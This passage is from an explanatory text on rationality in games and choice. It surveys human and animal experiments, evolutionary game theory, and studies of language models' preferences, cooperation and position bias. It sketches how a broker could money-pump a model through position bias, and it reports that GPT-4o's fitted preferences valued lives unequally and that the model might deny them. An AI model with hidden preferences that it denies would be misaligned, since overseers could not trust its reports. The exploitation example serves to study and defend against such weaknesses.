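But larger stakes can also make people less willing to rely on someone else's rationality. In another of Goeree and Holt's games, the first player chooses between a safe option and a risky one. If the first player takes the risk, the second player chooses between an outcome that is good for both and one that is worse for both. A rational second player chooses the good outcome, so the first player should take the risk. When the bad outcome cost the second player only 2 cents, about a third of the games ended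 as backward induction predicts. Goeree and Holt then multiplied the payoffs by five but kept that cost at 2 cents, and the share fell to 16%. The first player now had much more to lose from the second player's carelessness or spite, while the second player had no more reason to choose carefully.

Higher stakes can change what people want as well as how hard they think. Charles Holt and Susan Laury found in 2002 that people became more averse to risk when real prizes grew, but not when the prizes were hypothetical. A risk-averse player may reasonably choose differently in a game for thousands of dollars than in the same game for a few, so a change in behaviour at high stakes isn't by itself evidence that the low-stakes choices were mistakes.

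## What do experiments with animals show?

In some games chimpanzees come closer to Nash equilibrium than people do, even though they can't read a payoff table or discuss what their opponents know. Trial-and-error learning and natural selection can both lead to equilibrium without any player reasoning about the others. But neither makes animals perfectly consistent, and in decisions that involve no other player, several species make inconsistent choices that resemble human mistakes.

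### Adding a worse option

If an animal gives each option a fixed value, adding a bad option shouldn't affect how it chooses between two good ones. This remains true if the animal makes random errors of the kind quantal response equilibrium assumes. In that model, the ratio of the probability of choosing *a* to that of choosing *b* is e^(λ(u(*a*) − u(*b*))), which doesn't depend on what else is available.

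In *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002) found that adding a relatively unattractive third option changed the ratio of choices between the original two in both species. The animals shifted towards whichever original option was more like the new one. The jays even chose that option a larger share of the time than when they had only two options. If the values of the options are fixed, a new option can reduce an old one's share of choices but shouldn't increase it.

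Even an organism without a brain can show this effect. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) tested a slime mould, a single cell that creeps towards food and away from bright light. The moulds could choose between a food source with 3% oatmeal in the dark and one with 5% oatmeal in bright light, and they chose each equally often. Latty and Beekman then added a third source with 1% oatmeal in the dark, which is worse than 3% in the dark. Few moulds chose it, but according to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, about 80% now chose the 3% source and about 20% the 5% source.

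The moulds' choices between pairs of foods were transitive, so they met one requirement of consistency while breaking another. Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, describes how a cell can choose. Each part pulses faster near food and more slowly near light, and affects the rhythm of the parts next to it. The whole cell then flows towards the more attractive side. Colonies of house-hunting ants also choose collectively, but *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* reports that in some situations a worse third option doesn't affect their choice.

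Nematode worms can have cyclic preferences, like those of the woman in Memphis. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group of worms can produce such a cycle even if each worm is consistent, because different worms may rank the odours differently, but the researchers ruled out this explanation. They had to search for doses of the three odours that reliably produced the cycle, so it may be rare in nature.

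Some apparent contradictions in animals' choices may be due to hunger. An experimenter can describe three options to a person, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them. If one is a poor source of food, the animal may be hungrier by the time of the test, and a hungrier animal may reasonably choose differently. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, argue that some researchers have mistaken this effect for irrationality. The argument is harder to apply to the slime mould, which finds all the food sources during the test.

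The available options can also be evidence about what will be available later. A mediocre berry may be worth eating if the other food in sight suggests a poor area, but not if it suggests a rich one. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal that maximises its rate of food gain can violate transitivity for this kind of reason. Its choices look inconsistent to an experimenter who knows that the options will stay the same, but the animal may be following a rule that works well where options come and go.

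### Rats and monkeys as consumers

In other experiments, animals have been quite consistent. In the 1970s, John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and colleagues gave a few rats a budget of lever presses to spend on root beer and Tom Collins mix. When they raised the price of one drink, they also adjusted the budget so that each rat could still afford its old combination. The rats moved towards the drink that had become relatively cheaper. A rat that moved towards the other drink would have failed a revealed-preference test, because it would have chosen a combination that it had turned down when it could afford it at the old prices.

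Wolfram Schultz's group at Cambridge has tested rhesus monkeys against the axioms of expected utility. To satisfy continuity, a monkey should find some gamble between a large reward and a small one exactly as attractive as a medium reward. *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* reports that monkeys' choices met this condition, and that the probabilities at which they were indifferent defined a numerical utility function. The test is fairly mild, since none of the rewards was nearly as bad as the sudden death in Gustafsson's example of the candy lover.

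In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, two macaques chose between bundles of two liquids. Signals from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fitted the animals' indifference curves, which connect bundles that an animal likes equally.

Monkeys violate the independence axiom, as people do in the Allais paradox. *Risky choice* describes three rhesus monkeys that made thousands of choices between gambles. The experimenters changed both gambles in ways that shouldn't matter to an expected-utility maximiser. The monkeys seldom reversed their preference outright, perhaps because they had so much experience with the gambles, but how frequently they chose each one often changed noticeably. A model in which the monkeys distort probabilities, as people do in prospect theory, fitted their choices better than expected utility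 did. *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* (Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues, 2023) compared the two species directly and found that they made similar choices.

### Matching pennies

Monkeys learn to be unpredictable when an opponent punishes them for being predictable. The review *Neural correlates of economic game playing* describes an experiment in which rhesus monkeys played matching pennies against three computer programs. The simplest program chose between the two sides at random with equal probability. The monkeys tended to favour one side against this program, which did not reduce their wins because every strategy wins half the time against a random opponent.

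Another program looked for such a bias and exploited it. The monkeys then chose each side about equally often, but they tended to repeat a choice after a win and switch after a loss. When a third program exploited that pattern as well, their choices became harder to predict. So the monkeys moved towards equilibrium only as far as the opponent forced them to.

In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (2014), Martin, Bhui and colleagues had pairs of chimpanzees play similar games against each other by pressing a left or right button on touch screens. One animal, the matcher, got food if the choices matched, and the other, the mismatcher, got food if they differed. The chimpanzees played three games, including one called the inspection game, and only the matcher's rewards varied between games.

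The equilibrium prediction is as strange here as in Goeree and Holt's version of matching pennies, because a change in the matcher's rewards should change only the mismatcher's behaviour. For example, if the matcher earns three times as much for a match on the left as for one on the right, the mismatcher should press right three quarters of the time, which gives the matcher the same average reward on both sides.

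In equilibrium, mismatchers would press right 50%, 75% and 80% of the time in the three games. The chimpanzees in that role did so 50%, 73% and 79% of the time, and matchers stayed close to the predicted 50%. In the inspection game, the only one that people also played, the chimpanzees deviated from equilibrium by an average of 2 percentage points and the people by 13.5.

Practice doesn't fully explain this, since the chimpanzees were also closer in their first 400 rounds, the number that people played. Money doesn't seem to explain it either, since a group of people in Japan who played without financial rewards behaved much like a group in Bossou, Guinea, who played for large ones. But the conditions weren't identical, because the chimpanzees were paired as mother and offspring, while the people were strangers.

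Neither species knew the opponent's payoffs at the start, so neither could have calculated the equilibrium. Martin and colleagues found that chimpanzees responded more strongly than people to what the opponent had recently done. This explanation is less certain than the overall result, because the analysis left out a quarter of the chimpanzee sessions, in which an animal kept pressing the same side. They suggest that chimpanzees may have kept, and constantly practise, a skill in tracking rivals that humans partly lost as the brain specialised in language. That is speculative, but a player who responds quickly to an opponent's habits doesn't need a theory of the opponent's reasoning.

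### Blue jays and the next round

Animals have more trouble with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating is the better choice only if an animal values later rewards enough. Suppose a bird faces an opponent that plays tit for tat. Defecting once gets the bird 4 instead of 3 now. The opponent retaliates in the next round, so if the bird goes back to cooperating, it gets 0 instead of 3. The bird should therefore keep cooperating if it values a reward in the next round at more than a third of the same reward now.

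Many animals value delayed food much less than food they can eat at once. In 2002, David Stephens and colleagues tested whether this was why experiments had rarely found stable cooperation. In some conditions, captive blue jays could eat their food after each round. In others, it accumulated in view for several rounds before they could eat any, which made the immediate gain from defecting less tempting. Cooperation stayed high when the food accumulated and the opponent reciprocated, but declined in every other condition.

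The jays therefore behaved roughly as the theory predicts for impatient players. They needed only to experience what happened after each choice, not to know why the opponent reciprocated.

### Two ultimatum games with chimpanzees

Chimpanzees have also played the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a way to split a reward and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The results of the two best-known experiments seem to conflict.

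Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, tested how 11 chimpanzees divided ten raisins. The proposer chose between two trays by pulling one halfway towards the cages. The responder could then pull it the rest of the way, so that both could eat, or refuse by doing nothing for a minute. One tray always had 8 raisins for the proposer and 2 for the responder, and the split on the other tray varied.

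| Other tray (proposer/responder) | Proposers' choices of 8/2 | Refusals of 8/2 | Refusals of the other tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5/5** | 39 of 52 | 2 of 39 | 0 of 13 |
| **2/8** | 45 of 52 | 3 of 45 | 0 of 7 |
| **8/2** | 53 of 53 | 6 of 53 | (same offer) |
| **10/0** | 29 of 54 | 4 of 29 | 11 of 25 |

Overall, responders refused only 15 of the 166 offers of two raisins, or 9%. People who play these four games refuse the 8/2 offer most often when the proposer could have chosen an equal split. The chimpanzees refused it least often in that case, though the differences between the games could have been due to chance. They also showed little sign of anger, whereas in an earlier study in which their food was taken away, the same animals threw tantrums or displayed in 40% of trials.

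Proctor, Williamson and colleagues (2013), in *Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game*, used tokens instead of trays. The proposer chose between a token that gave each chimpanzee three banana slices and one that gave the proposer five and the responder one. The proposer then passed the token to the responder, who could accept the offer by handing the token to the experimenter. Six chimpanzees took part, two of them in both roles, which made four pairs with 24 trials each.

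When the partner was passive, the four chimpanzee proposers chose the equal split 13%, 0%, 17% and 14% of the time. These figures rose to 58%, 71%, 67% and 92% when the proposers needed the partner's cooperation. Proctor and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees and humans have similar preferences about how to divide rewards.

The designs differ in several ways that could affect the results. Jensen's chimpanzees operated a mechanical device with food in front of them, and seeing food can make it hard for a chimpanzee to hold back. The chimpanzees accepted 14 of the 25 offers of nothing, which Proctor and colleagues take as a sign that the animals may not have understood the task. But a responder who cares only about raisins gets nothing either way, so it has no strong reason to refuse such an offer. In follow-up trials, Jensen and colleagues also found that the animals could work out how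 much food the partner would get.

In Proctor's experiment, the proposer chose between tokens rather than directly between visible amounts of food, and the two animals had to interact to pass the tokens. No responder ever refused, even when offered one slice out of six. But refusing again meant doing nothing, this time for 30 seconds, and nobody had trained the chimpanzees to do it. When other researchers asked people to wait a minute to refuse an offer face to face, those people also accepted most offers. Neither animal experiment found responders who gave up food to punish an unfair proposer, but neither made refusing easy.

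The disagreement is about the proposers. A selfish proposer should choose the equal split only if it expects the responder to accept the unequal one less than 60% of the time, because 60% of five slices is three, the number it gets from an equal split. No responder refused, so proposers got two fewer slices each time they chose the equal split. They may have feared something other than refusal. In one pair, the responder spat water at the proposer three times and hit the mesh between them twice. Confusion could also have played a part, since two of the four proposers chose the equal split at rates not significantly different from chance, though the other two clearly favoured it.

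In a more recent experiment, two chimpanzee proposers competed for one responder, who could accept only one offer. *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024) reports that proposers increased their offers over time when they had a rival. A proposer who cares only about food has reason to do the same, so the larger offers needn't reflect a sense of fairness.

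### Equilibrium without reasoning

In 1982, David Harper published an experiment with 33 ducks on a pond in Cambridge. Two people stood some distance apart and threw pieces of bread. If one throws twice as often as the other, then in equilibrium, 22 ducks gather near the faster thrower and 11 near the slower one. Each duck then gets the same amount on average, and any duck that moves joins a more crowded group and gets less. The ducks split up in roughly these proportions in about a minute, before most of them had caught anything.

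John Nash saw that equilibrium didn't require sophisticated players. In his 1950 thesis, quoted in *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, he imagined large populations whose members didn't need to know the structure of the game or be able to reason about it, as long as they gathered evidence about which strategies did better.

Biologists went further and removed even the need to gather evidence. In evolutionary game theory, an animal can inherit its strategy, and its payoff is its number of offspring above or below some baseline. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the main idea in 1973. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that a small group of mutants can't displace once nearly everyone uses it. If u(*s*, *t*) is the payoff from playing *s* against *t*, then *s* is evolutionarily stable if, for every different strategy *t*,

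- u(*s*, *s*) ≥ u(*t*, *s*), and
- if these are equal, u(*s*, *t*) > u(*t*, *t*).

The first condition means that *s* is a best response to itself, so everyone playing *s* is a Nash equilibrium. The second condition covers mutants who do as well against the majority as the majority does against itself. These mutants must do worse against each other than the majority does against them, or their numbers could grow.

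The replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker formulated in 1978, describes how the population changes. If xᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy *i*, uᵢ is the average payoff of that strategy and ū is the average payoff of the whole population, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (uᵢ − ū)

A strategy that does better than average becomes more common, and one that does worse becomes rarer.

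The standard example is the Hawk-Dove game, where two animals compete for food. A Hawk fights for it, while a Dove gives way to a Hawk but shares with another Dove. The table gives the payoff to the animal in the row.

| | Meets a Hawk | Meets a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

Let h be the share of Hawks. A Hawk gets −h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − 3h on average, and a Dove gets 1 − h. The replicator equation then becomes

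dh/dt = h(1 − h)(1 − 2h)

When fewer than half the animals are Hawks, Hawks get a higher average payoff than Doves, so they leave more offspring and their share of the population grows. For example, when 20% are Hawks, a Hawk gets 1.4 on average and a Dove gets 0.8. The share of Hawks shrinks when it is above half, because Doves then get more. Unless the population starts with only one type, it ends up with half of each, which is the game's mixed Nash equilibrium.

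The same mixture is evolutionarily stable if each animal randomises instead. Against an animal that plays Hawk half the time, every strategy earns 1/2, so a mutant that plays Hawk with probability q does as well as the rest. But against that mutant, the usual strategy earns 1.5 − 2q, while another such mutant earns 1 − 2q². The usual strategy therefore earns 2(q − 1/2)² more, which is positive unless q is 1/2.

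In this outcome the animals get 1/2 each on average, less than the 1 each they would get if all were Doves. Under selection, a strategy spreads if it does better than the current average, even if its spread lowers that average.

Selection can reproduce the effects of beliefs about other players' rationality, even when no player has any beliefs about the others. In the three-by-three game used earlier to illustrate repeated elimination, Bob's strategy r always earns less than l, and Ann should avoid z if she believes that Bob is rational. If one population plays Ann's part and another plays Bob's, r dies out because it earns less than l. Once r is rare, z earns almost nothing and x earns at least about 1, so z dies out too.

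Equilibrium play is therefore not evidence of common knowledge of rationality, or even of rationality in the ordinary sense. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* lists several other processes whose average behaviour the replicator equation describes, including imitating successful players and some forms of reinforcement learning. So a program that has learned to play an equilibrium by trial and error may have no model of its opponent. A better test of reasoning is whether players respond correctly to an unfamiliar game before they can learn from experience, as in the ring games and guessing games.

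### When populations miss the equilibrium

Some Nash equilibria would not survive natural selection. Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Everyone choosing A is a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can gain by switching alone. But a few mutants who play B will sometimes meet each other and get 1, so B spreads until A has disappeared.

Other games have several stable outcomes, and the one a population reaches depends on where it starts. In the café game, a pair gets 3 each if both go to the first café, 1 each if both go to the second, and nothing if they go to different ones. If members of a population meet at random to play this game and a share x goes to the first café, going there earns 3x on average and going to the second earns 1 − x. When x starts below 1/4, the second café does better, and everyone ends up there with 1 each instead of 3. A small group that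 then tries the first café earns less than the rest and dies out.

The mix of strategies in a population may also never settle. Male side-blotched lizards come in three colours, each with a different mating strategy. Orange males beat blue ones, blue males beat yellow ones by cooperating, and yellow males beat orange ones by sneaking past them to mate. When one colour becomes common, the colour that beats it spreads, so their numbers rise and fall in a cycle.

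Under the replicator equation, a population playing ordinary rock-paper-scissors cycles in the same way and never reaches the equilibrium, in which one third play each move. Its long-run average still matches the equilibrium, so a researcher who recorded only averages could mistake a constantly changing population for one in equilibrium. Other games produce chaotic changes that are hard to predict even when the payoffs are known exactly.

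## Do language-model agents have consistent preferences?

Language models usually choose consistently between two options that clearly differ in value. When the options are close, the choice often depends on their order in the prompt or the wording of the question. A prompt can also replace one set of preferences with another, so it isn't always clear whose preferences an experiment has measured.

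Early tests suggested near-perfect consistency. In 2023, Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods, in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing money. Andrews reports that its average efficiency index was above 0.997, compared with 0.881 for the Dutch adults described earlier. But the tests were fairly easy to pass because they used only two goods and relatively few budgets.

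### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on a much wider range of 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. The models were shown two outcomes at a time and had to answer only "A" or "B" to indicate which they would prefer. Developers train models to avoid stating value judgements, and *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a forced choice avoids the evasive answers this training produces.

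Mazeika and colleagues asked each question repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has a mean utility 1 higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the observed choices. There are almost 125,000 possible pairs, so the procedure starts with a random selection and then concentrates on outcomes that it has rarely compared and whose estimated utilities are close.

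The fitted utilities predicted comparisons left out of the fit more accurately for larger models. They wouldn't predict these comparisons if a model's choices had no underlying order. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples.

The same method assigns a utility to a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. If the two prizes have utilities of 1 and −1, an expected-utility maximiser should treat the lottery like an outcome with a utility of 0. The method does not guarantee this result, because the scale of its utilities comes from how often the model's answers vary, not from the model's attitude to risk as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The average gap between a lottery's utility and the expected utility of its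 prizes shrank as models got larger. It also shrank for events without stated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, where the model had to judge each candidate's chances.

Some of the fitted preferences are disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

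When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was A. It always chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues think that models forced to choose express indifference by always answering "A" or always answering "B". Counting these answers as 50–50 made the utilities fit much better.

But the model may not be exactly indifferent. If it were, one more dollar should make it choose the money, as in the example of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, it would have something more like Thornley's preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign that preferences are becoming complete, but complete preferences can include indifference, so indecision could reflect either indifference or a preferential gap.

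### When an outcome gets better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes shows little unless it extends to new cases. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and made seven versions of each, from worst to best, by varying one feature. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same alternative.

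After screening, the study had 100 outcomes in seven versions each, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a test if, against the same alternative, it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. Across 16 set-ups, models passed 59.5% of these tests on average. Yet when they chose directly between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97% of the time. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the tests and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1%.

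The test is strict because one small dip in six steps counts as a failure. A model with an independent 8% chance of a dip at each step would pass only 61% of the time, so the average result is compatible with a dip at about one step in twelve. The test is also lenient in one respect, since a model whose choices did not respond to the improvements at all would pass every time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning, but its choices changed little from one version to the next, so some of that score may reflect insensitivity to the improvements.

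### Choices and effort

Even a consistent ranking may have little influence on what a model does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven more recent models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, technical failure reports and translations for a competition. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a specific outcome, which was either high or low in that model's ranking.

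Other language models judged the entries without seeing the promise. Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models that wrote them were able to do better, since entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time against entries written without one. When the prize would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor.

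A professional who did equally good work for every client would produce the same result, so the rankings may still be genuine. But they don't predict how hard a model will work, and researchers can't assume that a utility function fitted to forced choices also describes a model's motives.

### Reading a model's scores as utilities

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used the scores from which a model generates its answers. To write each token (a word or part of a word), a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It then picks one at random, with probabilities given by the same formula as in quantal response equilibrium. Logits replace expected payoffs, and 1/τ replaces λ, where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. If "A" and "B" have logits of 2 and 1, other tokens have negligible probability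 and the temperature is 1, the model answers "A" 73% of the time.

Economists also derive this formula from a random-utility model, in which a person adds a random error to the utility of each option and chooses the option with the highest total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the formula gives the exact choice probabilities. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the logits of "A" and "B" as the utilities of the two options. Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but researchers can read a model's logits directly if its weights are public.

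This equivalence is purely mathematical. It also holds when a model completes the phrase "the capital of France is", so it doesn't show that the model has preferences. The ranking of logits within a single prompt is also transitive, because logits are numbers. Logits behave like preferences only if they stay consistent from one prompt to another.

Buchanan and Foster tested this with twelve models. Most prompts described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk) and asked for a one-letter answer. Scores run from 0 to 1.

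| What a consistent model should do | Range of average scores |
|---|---|
| Answer with one of the letters on offer | 0.758–1.000 |
| Favour a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 |
| Switch preference somewhere between a worse portfolio and a better one | 1.000 |
| Have transitive preferences | 0.857–1.000 |
| Choose "A" and "B" equally often if they are the same portfolio | 0.000–0.836 |
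| Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one appears | 0.122–0.920 |

Eleven of the models scored at least 0.957 on transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. The models did worst when the test changed something that shouldn't affect their choices. When both options were the same portfolio, several models almost always picked the same letter. Adding a worse third portfolio shifted the odds between the original two in every model. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. Jays and slime moulds have also changed their choices when a worse third option was added.

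Position mattered most when the options were close in value. Buchanan and Foster showed seven models each pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better. It happened in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% of pairs where both portfolios had equal fitted utility for that model.

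### Exploiting the inconsistencies

Buchanan and Foster say that position bias has no economic consequence when the portfolios are identical, since the investor gets the same thing either way. It could be costly when the portfolios are close but not identical. Suppose a model holds portfolio X, likes portfolio Y about equally, and tends to pick whichever option comes first. A broker offers to swap X for Y for a one-cent fee and lists the swap first, so the model accepts. The broker then offers to swap back for another cent, again listing the swap first, and the model ends up with X and two cents less. Neither offer is plainly bad, so the model's perfect record of rejecting plainly worse portfolios wouldn't protect it. A simple defence is to ask the model in both orders and trade only if the answers agree.

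Andrews reports that in 2025 Alina Chadwick and colleagues found language models with intransitive preferences that money pumps could directly exploit. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* makes the stronger claim that any program that works by predicting the next word is guaranteed to have intransitive preferences when prompted to choose. Four of the twelve models Buchanan and Foster tested had perfect transitivity scores, but a limited set of questions can't rule out cycles among other choices. A broker could know from a proof that a cycle exists without knowing where to find it or whether it is worth exploiting.

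### Measuring and changing a model's caution

Buchanan and Foster also estimated how much each model dislikes risk. They assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, has the utility

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where a higher β means more caution. All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011.

Suppose a safe portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while a risky one has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%. Their utilities are 5 − 125β and 12 − 1,044β, so the risky one has higher utility if β is below 7/919, or about 0.0076. Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B), with a β of 0.003, should therefore favour the risky portfolio, while Mistral's Ministral 3, with a β of 0.011, should favour the safe one.

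But when Buchanan and Foster put the same information in a more compact format, Ministral's β fell to 0.004, which would make it favour the risky portfolio too. Llama 3.1 (8B)'s β fell from 0.009 to 0.0002, which would make it almost indifferent to risk. Gemma 4's β was much steadier, with estimates between 0.0044 and 0.0050 for all three wordings they tried.

A developer can also choose a model's risk attitude. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) on pairs of portfolios. They chose a value of β, used it to calculate the difference in utility between the portfolios in each pair, and trained the model until the gap between its logits for "A" and "B" was proportional to that difference. On new pairs, the estimated β was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045.

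They also trained the model to ignore the order of the options, and its score for identical portfolios rose from 0.836 to more than 0.98. The more cautious version became more sensitive to a worse third portfolio, even though they had also trained it not to be. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether these preferences would carry over to other kinds of decision.

### Answering at once or reasoning first

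A model forced to answer in one token cannot write out its reasoning first, and Buchanan and Foster compare such answers to people's fast, intuitive judgements. If the model reasons first, its final letter depends on the text it has just written. A large gap between the logits may then show only that the written reasoning ended in a clear conclusion, even if the two options were nearly equal in value.

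Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Models of different families and sizes satisfied these axioms more often when they used reasoning. However, some of the tasks stated a goal. If a prompt tells a model to make as much money as possible, consistent answers show that it can pursue that goal, but not that it has a stable preference of its own.

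In other tasks, which did not specify a goal, the reasoning models still tended to maximise expected gains. For example, a small Qwen 3 model switched sharply from a sure payment to a gamble at about the point where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure amount.

Buchanan and Foster got less encouraging results when they told four small models to explain their reasoning before answering. Llama 3.1 (8B) became more biased towards the first option. Given two portfolios it otherwise preferred equally, it would pick the first 93% of the time, up from 54%. Qwen 3 (8B) switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second. Telling a model to explain its reasoning may work less well than using a built-in reasoning mode, but built-in modes also have mixed effects. In Ajayi and colleagues' tests, reasoning raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 41.3% to 58.6% but lowered GLM-4.5's from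 79.5% to 70.7%.

### The model's preferences, the persona's or the user's?

Mazeika and colleagues also had a model answer as various American politicians. The utilities it produced as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. One model can therefore produce many different utility functions, each of which might be internally consistent.

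Emotional personas have a similar effect. When Tak and colleagues told their Qwen 3 model to act as though it were afraid, it almost never gambled. When they told it to be angry, it gambled more, even when the gamble paid less on average than the sure payment. These prompts also made the model's preferences slightly less consistent, since it satisfied the four axioms slightly less often.

Professional roles can also reduce consistency. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen, who found that personas such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made models considerably more likely to fail revealed-preference tests. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) found that consistency depends on the assigned persona, the stereotypes attached to it and the persona that the model adopts by default, so leaving out the role doesn't make the model neutral. Andrews recommends giving the model one role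 for each set of questions and testing consistency only within that role.

An agent that shops or invests for someone should use that person's preferences. Many systems use a language model to turn a user's description of what they want into numbers that another program can act on. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that a model's average dollar valuations for such a user were inconsistent with a single stable utility function. A description also can't cover every decision. If an investor doesn't mention risk, her agent will use the model's default attitude to risk, which may depend on how she formatted the request.

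### What would count as a stable utility function?

A utility function that is allowed to depend on every detail of the prompt can fit any behaviour, even that of a robot that only twitches. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which changes to the prompt should affect the model's choice. New information about the user's goals should, but the order of the options and their letter labels shouldn't. A stable utility function fitted to one set of prompts would still predict the model's choices when only these irrelevant details changed. To describe an agent, it would also have to predict what the model does when it isn't asked to compare two outcomes.

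Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated when they translated the questions into six other languages, changed the labels or put the questions after long passages about software. But outcomes that differ as widely as an asteroid impact and a free kayak can produce a high correlation even if a model reverses many of its choices between options it values similarly. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time.

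In a game, the player is the model together with its prompt. An opponent who has tested the same model thoroughly may still not know the player's payoffs, because whoever wrote the prompt can keep it secret.

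## How do language-model agents play, and what do they expect of others?

Language models released in 2025 and 2026 play many competitive games in similar ways, but some cooperate about 70% of the time and others almost never. They randomise badly unless they have a random-number tool. Most also play as though other AI systems reason further than people do. Some of these expectations are reasonable, but they differ too much between models for rationality to be common knowledge.

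### Cooperating in the last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models ranged from GPT-4o Mini, a 2024 model, to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all recent when the results appeared in April 2026. They had similar scores in coordination games, auctions and other contests. But in games like the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot versions.

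Newer models were sometimes more cooperative than older ones and sometimes less. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. A company that upgrades the model behind its negotiating agent may therefore find that the agent cooperates much more or much less than before.

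Most of these games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 5 and the partner 0. Three models illustrate the main patterns of cooperation:

| | All rounds | Last round | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 71.5% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
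| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 56.2% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 1.5% | under 3% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The first two columns aren't strictly comparable. Claude and Gemini played only against fixed programs such as tit for tat, and only once in each setting, while GPT-5 Nano also played other language models. But the difference in opponents can hardly explain why Claude reciprocated cooperation 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano only 2.1%.

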